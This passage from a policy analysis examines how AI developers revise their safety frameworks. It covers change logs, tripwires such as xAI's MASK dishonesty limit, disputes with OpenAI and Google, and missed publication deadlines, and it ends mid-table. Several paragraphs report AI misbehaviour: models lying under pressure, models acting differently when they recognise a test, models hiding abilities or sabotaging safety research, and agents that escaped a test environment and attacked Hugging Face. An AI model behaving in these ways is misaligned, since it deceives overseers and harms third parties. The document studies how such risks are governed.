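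SaferAI's table leaves out another change in the same sentence. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, while under version 3.0 it must have "been used" to do so. A model that could cause the speed-up but has not yet done so therefore met the old threshold but does not meet the new one. Google still sets earlier alert thresholds, which prompt it to analyze the risk and draw up a response plan, so it could still respond before the acceleration happens.

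Version 3.0 also drops a sentence from version 2.0, in which Google wrote that if available protections might be insufficient, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The new text still requires an internal review before release but no longer includes the option of halting development. The old sentence was not a firm promise, since it said "may", but it was the closest the document came to a pledge to pause.

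Stelling and colleagues judge Google's treatment of rival models somewhat too severely. Version 2.0 already let Google lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than other widely available models. It also warned that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped that general warning and made the comparison with rivals part of individual release decisions.

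Other changes made the framework stricter. Google used to require a review of the safety case only before a general public release. It now requires one before any external release, and before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached one of the research thresholds. It also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Google's announcement mentioned the additions and described the other changes in flattering terms. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions of the capability levels to identify the threats that most need strict governance. "Sharpened" is a strange way to describe removing a number, although a narrower definition can be sharper in the sense that it covers fewer cases. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, repeated the company's account, describing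 the changes as refinements that would separate routine concerns from the most consequential threats. The framework ended with a section called "Past Updates and Changes", which listed only the dates of the two earlier versions.

xAI's revision was simpler. By SaferAI's account, its framework of February 2025 used "would" for commitments and the August version used "may" throughout. In February xAI undertook to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In August it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement, and no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remained. xAI had labeled the February text a draft, which makes the retreat less surprising, but a reader who saw only the August version would not know that there had been a retreat at all.

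### The records that already exist

Anthropic keeps the most detailed change log of any frontier developer. The log, at the back of its Responsible Scaling Policy, goes back to September 2023 and gives reasons for most changes. A separate version-history page (Anthropic, 2026) has short summaries and links to redlines, which are copies that mark deletions and insertions. A dispute in May 2025 tested how much this record helps an outsider.

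Anthropic's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher levels for more dangerous models. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, which it applied as a precaution. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Garrison Lovely (2025) wrote that the policy in force did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this, but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, which were still missing.

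Anthropic had weakened its framework by dropping that promise on March 31, 2025, 52 days before the release, so the release did not break the text in force. In the change log, Anthropic explained that defining the next level's tests in advance would "add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

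But the reason was hard to find. On the version-history page, Anthropic described the March revision as "minor updates clarifying" its thresholds, and it listed the new promise without the one it replaced. Even Lovely, a journalist looking for exactly this change, had to add after publication that a redline linked from the page discussed it. That redline was probably the one for version 2.2, released in mid-May, because the page has none for version 2.1, where the change happened. It also has none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two big rewrites.

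Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic made another change that it called "a minor revision". Its ASL-3 security standard already excluded protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued in the log that only a "relatively small number of employees" could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. That may be right, but Anthropic did not say how many employees that was, and nobody outside the company can check whether the change was minor.

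Anthropic's log can be very clear. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic recorded that it would share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The entry includes both rules and Anthropic's reason, which is that some material had become too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. A non-expert can see at once that fewer people will read the full report, and can judge whether the reason is good enough.

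By contrast, the entry for version 3.0, by far the largest change in the policy's history, has only two sentences. One calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and the other links to a blog post. Anthropic (2026) explained the update at length in that post, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that a company can revise a framework openly, but the log entry itself gives almost no detail. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force until then, committed Anthropic to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Whether a link meets that commitment is open to dispute.

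Google has improved since September 2025. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, 2026, ends with a log of six points, such as new lower-level thresholds and tighter security against insiders. GovAI's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) judges the update an improvement overall, which seems fair. But all six points describe what Google added, expanded or reorganized, and none gives the old wording or a reason. The log also misses at least one loosening. In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 it promises only to review it that often. An annual review is arguably the more sensible rule, since a framework that still works needs no update, but the log would have been the place to explain that.

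Outsiders can also keep their own records. The Midas Project lists the changes it finds in AI companies' policies on a site called the AI Safety Watchtower. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its transparency page the commitments it made to the White House in 2023, and TechCrunch reported it. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to the page to avoid confusion. The group caught a deletion that the company had not announced, but only the company could explain whether it had dropped the commitments or just reorganized the page.

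Open Terms Archive, a project that began in the French foreign ministry, does similar work on a larger scale for the terms of service and privacy policies of online platforms. A volunteer tells its software which document to watch and which part of the web page holds the text. The software fetches the page several times a day, strips out the layout and saves a new version whenever the words change, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. This would work for safety frameworks, but a person would still have to notice when a company publishes a new version at a different address. Google has published each version of its framework as a new file at a new address, so software watching the old address would keep finding the old text.

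A company can't easily slant automatic records, because the software saves every change, including embarrassing ones. But these records don't explain the changes, and a corrected typo and a deleted pause pledge look the same in them.

### What the law requires after a change

California and the European Union both require companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but each covers something the other leaves out. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must conspicuously publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

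The Act does not define "material", so the company makes the first judgment about which changes need explaining. It does not have to print the old wording, name the person who approved the change or admit that the new rule is looser. Because it has 30 days to publish its justification, a company seems free to loosen a threshold and release a model that the old threshold would have caught before explaining the change. The duty to explain changes also applies only to the framework that the company publishes under the Act, which in Anthropic's case is not its detailed policy.

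The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to a better record. Every framework update must include a version number, a date and a change log "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with no exception for changes the company considers immaterial. Signatories must send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but they have to publish only a summarized version, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

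Google has signed the Code, so EU officials may hold a full account of why it removed "e.g. 2x", while the public has only the word "sharpened". The simplest legal improvement would be to combine the two duties by requiring companies to publish an EU-style log on California's terms.

### What a standard entry would hold

Neither law prescribes the form of an entry. A useful entry would cover a single commitment and give the date, the old and new wording, the direction of the change, the reason, the person or body that approved it, and any model release pending at the time. Here is how an outsider could fill one in for Google's research threshold.

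| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | September 22, 2025 (version 2.0 to version 3.0) |
| Old wording | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" |
| New wording | "Has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Direction | Weaker, because being able to cause the speed-up no longer counts. Also harder to check, because the example figure and the fixed baseline are gone |
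| Reason | None given for this change. Google wrote only that it had "sharpened" its definitions in general |
| Approver | Not named. Google refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Release pending | Not stated. Google released Gemini 3 Pro eight weeks later, on November 18, 2025 |

Three of the fields are empty or nearly empty, which is itself informative. Google may well have had a good reason to remove the figure. The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. Anthropic kept a doubling in its own version of this threshold, but it has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Google removed the figure because it could not measure a doubling reliably, it could have said so in one sentence.

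Companies would probably resist the last field most, since release dates are commercially sensitive. They could instead state whether they expect to release a major model within, for instance, 90 days, which would tell competitors little. The field is worth arguing for because the timing of a change is often the best clue to its motive. Anthropic's two revisions before Opus 4 came 52 days and eight days ahead of the release, and a reader who saw those numbers next to the changes would know to ask whether the release had prompted them.

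The reason field can also mislead if it leaves out the history. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six, and wrote in the log that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic also disclosed on the version-history page that it had missed the three-month interval by three days. A reader needs both facts to judge the change, so a good entry would include both.

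### Who decides that a change is a weakening

The company knows best what it intended by a change, but it has a strong incentive to describe the change favorably. Google said it "sharpened" a threshold, and Anthropic said it "clarified" its policy in the revision that dropped the ASL-4 promise. Watchdogs tend to err in the other direction, because their job is to find weakened commitments.

A mechanical test would leave less room for argument. If the old text forbade something that the new one allows, the change is weaker in that respect, whatever the motive. If the new text forbids something that the old one allowed, the change is stricter in that respect. Many changes will be both. When Anthropic replaced its promise about ASL-4 tests with a promise to reconsider every threshold, it gave up one duty and took on another, so the label would be "mixed". The test does not establish whether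 the exchange made anyone safer. Experts would still have to judge that, but everyone could see the change they were arguing about.

The test works poorly on vague wording. If the old text required "adequate" safeguards and the new one requires "appropriate" ones, nobody can name conduct that one forbids and the other permits. Google's removal of its "2x" figure is similar. A separate label for changes that make a promise harder to check would flag these cases without implying that the company lowered its standards.

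The company could fill in the direction field first, and an outside reviewer could confirm it or record a disagreement beside it. At Anthropic, the outside reviewer who already checks the company's procedures about once a year could do this, since Anthropic's policy requires it to record differences between versions in the change log. The reviewer could check that the log is complete without judging whether the policy is good. At other companies, a regulator might do this, or a group like SaferAI, which would have to disclose its own interests, as SaferAI did over its work on G42's framework.

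A company could still hide a weakening by bundling it with other changes in a single log entry. Version 3.0 of Google's framework added a threshold for manipulation, widened reviews before release and loosened definitions, and one entry covering all of these changes could truthfully be marked "stricter". Each entry should therefore cover one commitment. Deliberate bundling is hard to prove, and bundling is often innocent because companies save up changes for the next version.

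Rewriting is the more serious problem. A redline matches sentences, so when few survive, it marks nearly everything as new, and commitments can disappear without leaving a visible gap. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" in an early version of its framework to look for new kinds of risk, because its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. When they scored the industry's current frameworks on finding unknown risks, no company got more than 10%.

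Lawmakers have long dealt with this difficulty. When the British Parliament combines several old statutes into a new one, the government's drafters publish tables showing where each old provision has gone. A developer could do the same by numbering its commitments and listing, for every rewrite, which ones it kept, changed or dropped. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite needed such a table more than any other revision so far. The table would have shown in one line what happened to the pause pledge, for readers who would not read both the new policy and the post explaining it.

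### What investors do with changed wording

Even a perfect change log works only if people read it. The closest evidence on whether people react to quiet changes of wording comes from finance, where companies must file long reports every year and mostly copy the previous year's text. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US public companies filed from 1995 to 2014. It compared each report with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of text similarity. It then sorted the companies into five groups by how much their wording had changed and followed their share prices.

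Companies that changed their wording did worse afterward. An investor who bought shares in the group with the fewest changes and bet against the group with the most would have earned roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. For changes in the section where companies describe their risks, the figure reached 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year. Changed wording also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Yet share prices barely moved when the reports came out. Investors could have compared each report with the previous year's, but they responded only over the following months.

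These investors had better reasons to pay attention than almost anyone reading an AI safety framework. They had money at stake, the reports arrived on a known schedule, and a simple text comparison would have shown them the changes. If they overlooked a reworded risk section, a customer or a voter is unlikely to spot "may" where "would" used to be. The finance result also depends on later news correcting the price. A weakened safety promise may never produce such news, or only after a disaster, so the delay could last much longer.

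The comparison is less discouraging in two respects. Investors had thousands of reports to follow, whereas only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, so one diligent reader could cover them all. The study also ended in 2014, and software that compares documents is now cheap and common. But annual reports change so little that any change is a warning, whereas frameworks are young and companies revise them often and for good reasons, so readers learn very little from the mere fact of a change. Most of the information is in the direction of the change and the reason for it, but software cannot fill in those fields reliably and companies now tend to leave them out.

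Journalists will not print a redline and few legislators will open one, so somebody needs to summarize the log. Each entry could begin with a one-sentence summary for people who will read nothing else, and the outside reviewer could check that sentence along with the direction of the change. For Google's research threshold, the sentence could be: "We used to treat this line as crossed once our AI could speed up AI progress substantially, but now we wait until it has done so."

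## Can a tripwire be worded so that anyone can see it crossed?

A change log shows that a company has altered a promise, but to see whether the company is keeping it, outsiders need something in the text that they can compare with events. A tripwire can supply this because it names a capability or test result that obliges the developer to take a stated action. Whether outsiders can tell that a model has crossed it depends largely on the wording.

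### How an if-then commitment works

A tripwire is the first half of an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, using the example of a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

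In that example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and it must store the model's weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as warning signs appeared.

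Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about AI could still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects the danger soon would get strong protections soon, and someone who thinks it is far away would expect the rule to require little except testing.

The trigger is easy to understand, but it is hard to tell whether a model meets it. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, some money and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group given everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests ask the model questions instead. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole task, so a model that does badly probably can't help a novice make the weapon, but one that does well may or may not be able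 to.

Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests suggest a model is close to having the ability. When he wrote, he thought even the best models probably lacked it. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models as highly capable in biology and releasing them with extra safeguards, so where the line falls is now a practical question.

To tell without expert help that a tripwire has been crossed, a reader needs a trigger in plain words, a published result from a test of that trigger, and a stated consequence with a date. The test also needs a date, because a company that never tests a model will never find that the model has crossed the line.

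### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) contains one of the simplest tripwires in the industry. The company would release a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks each question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same matter neutrally to establish what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

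Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But xAI also wrote in the card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running the test. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding tools do.

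xAI had another defense available. At the end of its framework, it wrote that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. Its example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders, which is a long way from selling a coding tool to businesses. xAI did not invoke this exception in the card and did not mention the limit there at all. The release looks like a plain violation, although the exception gives xAI some room to call it a disputed reading.

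Even this breach didn't reach the news until about five weeks after the release. xAI had given the limit as "1 out of 2" in one document and the result as "71.9" in a table in another, so somebody had to compare them. AI Lab Watch did, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53.

The table shows what xAI's later models scored.

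| Model | Date of results | Dishonesty rate | Against the limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Under with reasoning, over without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Under |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% on a modified test, with no score for its multi-agent mode | Under where tested |
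| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 0.67% on a regraded test | No limit in force |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% on a regraded test | No limit in force |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* show a gap in the rule. Which side of the line the model fell on depended on its reasoning setting, which lets it work through a problem before it answers, and xAI had not specified which setting counted.

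xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 49%, which met the limit by about ten questions out of 1,000. If those questions are a random sample of the situations that might tempt a model to lie, the standard error of the score is about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016). Grok 4.1 could easily have exceeded the limit on a fresh set of similar questions. xAI kept its promise, but the result is only weak evidence that the model was safer than one scoring 51%.

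The limit briefly had legal force because xAI (2025) repeated it in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. For its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI then used "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. It gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with their instructions.

On June 30, 2026, xAI published a new framework with no numerical limit on risk, including on MASK. It now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a score on a regraded test as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The regrading excludes answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, which seems fair because playing a role is not lying. But xAI could have set a stricter limit on the corrected test. A limit of 5% would have allowed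 both Grok 4.5 and the model in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, whose dishonesty rate was nearly three times that of Grok 4.5.

### OpenAI and the missing condition

OpenAI's tripwire for GPT-5.3-Codex was a written description, and The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about how many conditions it contained. The Midas Project said a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require safeguards against misalignment, while OpenAI added a second condition, the ability to work independently for long periods.

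OpenAI set out the second condition in the safety report it published with the model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company described that passage as a clarification. It also told Fortune that the model had completed its full testing process. OpenAI's proxy tests, which measure related skills instead of the ability itself, had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

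OpenAI's reading has a sensible argument behind it. The disputed safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do so. But the company announced the extra condition along with the release that depended on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording beforehand, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, also saw no ambiguity in the documents.

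OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold in cybersecurity, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution. This makes the case harder for a lay reader to follow, because the company can point to safeguards it activated while its critics point to different ones it did not.

#### What happened to the complaint

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project made its allegation. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and Nolan reported that the dispute could become the law's first test. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it would enforce the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

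Ten months later, no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Attorney General's office found no violation or is still looking. The Attorney General must begin publishing annual reports under the law in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but the state's anonymous summaries may not answer that question.

The state has since sued OpenAI over a different event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He filed suit on November 16.

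The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

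No court has tested these claims yet. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex required officials to decide what a sentence in a company document meant, and no visible action followed. But the Hugging Face attack had a victim and a date, and a lawsuit followed within four months. The state could also treat a company's broken assurances as ordinary deception, without first settling what its safety framework required.

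In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors.

### Google and the word "material"

Google's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think was about Google's promise of new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google said was the underlying model, scored 31.1%.

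Most people would call that a material increase, at least on that test. Google's first defense was that the older model's evaluations still applied. That is a reasonable point about where the abilities came from, but Google had made a promise about the performance of an update, and an update can perform much better on the same underlying model. Google could have argued instead that skill at abstract puzzles has little to do with the dangers in its framework, but that would mean reading "performance" as "performance on dangerous tasks".

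Google's second defense, that it had run further safety checks, was stronger. If it did, it may have kept its promise, because the wording Gallagher quotes commits Google to evaluating the model but does not mention publishing the results. Outsiders had no results to read on the day of the release, so they could not tell whether Google had kept its promise.

### What a number gains and loses

xAI's breach was easy to see once someone had compared two figures, while specialists could still argue about OpenAI's. A number also lets people judge the standard itself. Anyone can ask why a company would accept a model that lies on 49% of a test's questions, whereas very few people could say whether "sufficiently minimize" is a strict requirement or a loose one.

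The same people can misread the number, however. "A model that lies more than half the time" sounds like a description of ordinary use, but MASK is designed to pressure models to lie. A user who asked Grok Code Fast 1 for help with a program would not have received false answers 72% of the time. A company that wants its tripwire to inform the public should explain what the test does in the same sentence that states the tripwire.

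A number can also measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do" with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. That may be slightly too harsh, since a model that readily lies under pressure would be harder to supervise. But a dangerous model could still score well on MASK, and xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

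Karnofsky's account of testing helps to explain why companies abandon numerical thresholds. The inexpensive tests that produce clear scores are easier than the dangerous task, so a model will often cross a threshold based on them before it becomes dangerous. The developer then has to delay a model it believes is safe, which gives it a good argument for dropping the threshold. If it sets the threshold higher to avoid false alarms, it may miss the danger. Either way, staff may come under pressure to judge that the model has not reached the threshold.

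A tripwire that describes the danger itself avoids some of this. For example, "could give a novice a substantial chance of making a weapon" covers methods that no test designer has thought of. But someone has to decide whether a model fits the description, and at present the company does. This was harder in OpenAI's case because its interpretation of its tripwire depended on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure definitively.

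### Rewriting Google's promise

Google's promise to test updated models is worth rewriting because it consists of two descriptions and has already caused a dispute. A plain version might read, "If an updated model scores at least 10 points higher than the last version we fully tested, on any test on our public list, we will repeat our safety tests before releasing it and publish the results on the day of release."

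The table compares the two wordings on the Deep Think update and four invented cases.

| Case | Google's wording | Plain rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think rises from 31.1% to 84.6% on a reasoning test | Disputed | New tests required, if that test is on the list |
| Google releases three updates, each adding 9 points | Google could call each one immaterial | New tests required at the second update, when the total reaches 18 points |
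| A model gains the ability to operate a computer, but its scores stay the same | New tests probably required | No new tests required |
| A model that already scores 95% on every listed test improves further | Depends on Google's judgment | No new tests possible under the rule, because no score can rise by 10 points |
| A model improves by 12 points on a listed test of translation | Google could reasonably decline | New tests required, probably for nothing |

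The rewrite settles the Deep Think dispute, and a reporter could apply it in an afternoon, but it drops "meaningful new capabilities", the more important half of the original promise. Some of the most worrying changes come from giving a model new tools, and these may not affect its scores at all. The rewrite also depends on a good list of tests, which somebody would have to update as models reached the top score on each one. If Google chose the list alone, it could leave out the tests on which it expected the largest gains.

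Google could keep its original wording and add the numerical rule as a minimum. It would then have to test again after any meaningful new capability, and always after a 10-point rise. Ignoring the minimum would be a clear violation, though people could still argue about whether other new capabilities were meaningful. The rule would require some unnecessary testing, as in the translation case, but that burden seems small for a company that releases a few major updates a year.

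xAI's limit could have worked in a similar way. A score above 50% might have obliged the company to publish an explanation within 14 days and have an outside expert review it, instead of blocking the release outright. That would have been a weaker consequence than the one xAI promised, but the company might have followed it, and a missing explanation on the fifteenth day would have been obvious to everyone.

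### Lines that governments would draw

Companies can rewrite their own tripwires, as xAI did with its limit on lying and Anthropic did with its pause pledge. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal launched in September 2025, instead urges governments to set shared limits for all providers of advanced AI. It calls for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

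A common set of international red lines would spare non-experts much of the work of recognizing a breach. Most people already understand that crossing a red line is serious, and they wouldn't have to compare a dozen company documents with different vocabularies. A company also couldn't soften an international rule a week before a release.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no sign of such an agreement. The appeal sets a clear date, so anyone will be able to see whether governments have met it. But they never promised to meet it, so missing it will not breach a commitment.

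The appeal's short text also leaves governments to draw the red lines. It names dangers as different as engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment. A government could plausibly ban AI systems that help people make biological weapons, but it is hard to see what a red line against unemployment would forbid developers from doing.

The main objection is that a line can be simple to state but very hard to verify. "No AI system may enable a novice to make a weapon of mass destruction" is a clear rule, but checking it fully would require an experiment that nobody can run. A model that seems to lack the ability may show it when prompted differently, trained further or given better tools. Test results can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorized the answers. An international inspector would face these problems too, probably with less access to the model than its developer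 has.

A tripwire is easier to verify when it concerns what a developer does. For example, a rule might forbid releasing a frontier model until an independent tester has published its results. Any journalist could check whether the results came out before the model did. The rule would catch a company that skipped the test, but a company that obeyed it could still release a dangerous model if the test was too easy.

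## Should a missed deadline be reported like an accident?

A chemical plant explosion happens at a known time and place, so reporters have a story that day. There is no such event when a company misses a deadline to publish a safety document. Its website looks the same the day after the due date as the day before, and the company has no reason to point out that it is late. A reporter who notices on the second day has only a minor story. By the hundredth day the lapse is serious, but nothing new has happened to report.

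A missed deadline is the easiest kind of breach to judge, but it is hard to get people to notice that something is missing. One remedy is to create an event by having somebody issue a short, dated notice when a promised document does not arrive, much as a factory has to report an accident.

### The Seoul date passes

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in France on February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025) treated that day as the deadline and graded the sixteen original signatories on a public scorecard, the Seoul Commitment Tracker. On February 19, it announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

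The figure of ten includes companies with weak frameworks as well as companies that missed the deadline. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework shortly before the summit, because the tracker also judged what the frameworks contained. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds across the frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Readers who saw only the headline number could not tell a company that had published a weak framework from one, like Mistral, that had published nothing.

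According to METR's comparison of frameworks, ten of the original sixteen companies had published one by December 2025. xAI published its final version six months after the summit. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline.

The text of the commitments archived by AGORA has no provision for lateness. Companies had to explain publicly why they revised a published framework, but not why they had failed to publish one.

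### xAI's two deadlines

xAI did publish something on February 10. The document that xAI (2025) released that day had "Draft" in its title and covered only "future models not currently in development", which left out every model the company was then selling. Most of its thresholds were placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills, for example, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI also wrote that its plans for preventing loss of control were "not yet fully developed", and that it planned to release an updated version within three months.

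Three months from February 10 was May 10. xAI (2025) reissued the draft on February 20 with the same sentence, so a generous reader could put the deadline at May 20. xAI published no new version by either date. It released the final framework on August 20, 191 days after the summit opened and 102 days after May 10.

These two lapses differ in kind. On the Seoul date, xAI could say that it published a framework on time, since the commitments do not rule out drafts. Critics could reply that signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and that writing "X%" does not set one. The critics have the better argument, but their reading is disputed. The May date is a much simpler case. xAI set that date itself, in writing, and missed it. Its only excuse in the wording is that "we plan to" is a little weaker than "we will".

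Even specialists have confused xAI's two deadlines. Gallagher wrote that xAI's August version came six months after "its self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments". It did come six months after the Seoul deadline, but xAI did not set that deadline alone. Its self-imposed deadline was in May, and it missed that one by a little over three months. If someone who tracks these companies professionally can confuse the dates, an ordinary reader is unlikely to keep them apart.

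In July 2025, two months after its own deadline for publishing a safety framework, xAI released Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the model came without a safety report, and according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it had no meaningful safeguards at release. Publishing a framework in May might not have changed that, since xAI broke the August version within a week, but reporters could have compared the release with a rule.

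The draft had listed eleven examples, but the August version set two firm limits. One was the limit on lying, and the other required models to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI opened the document with the date of its latest update and did not say there that the document was late.

### How outsiders made news of Google's delay

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. When Fortune asked about this on April 2, Google said the documentation was "forthcoming". A week later there was still none, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer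 report in late June.

It is unclear whether Google was late, because none of its promises, including its 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on major new models, set a date. Google called the March version a preview, and in May it said that a fuller report would come once the final version was generally available. On that reading, nothing was due in March. Critics replied that anyone could already use the model, and that this is what matters for safety.

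The delay returned to the news in August. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) described an open letter, signed by 60 UK lawmakers and published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". By then the short card had been public for more than four months and the longer report for two. The letter prompted the coverage, since nothing about the documents had changed that week.

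The lawmakers' reprimand did produce some information. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, a spokesperson said that the institute and other outside testers had done so, and that Google was meeting its commitments. The lawmakers also asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Those two changes would set due dates for future reports, which would probably be more useful than the reprimand.

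Letters like this are a poor substitute for a routine process. Somebody has to organize a campaign and get dozens of lawmakers to sign, and they will do that more readily for Google than for a smaller company. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had also been late, publishing the safety report for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool. No group of lawmakers wrote to OpenAI about that.

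### What existing incident rules cover

Several schemes already require or invite people to report AI incidents, some of them within hours. The table sets out the main ones.

| Scheme | What counts | Time limit | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
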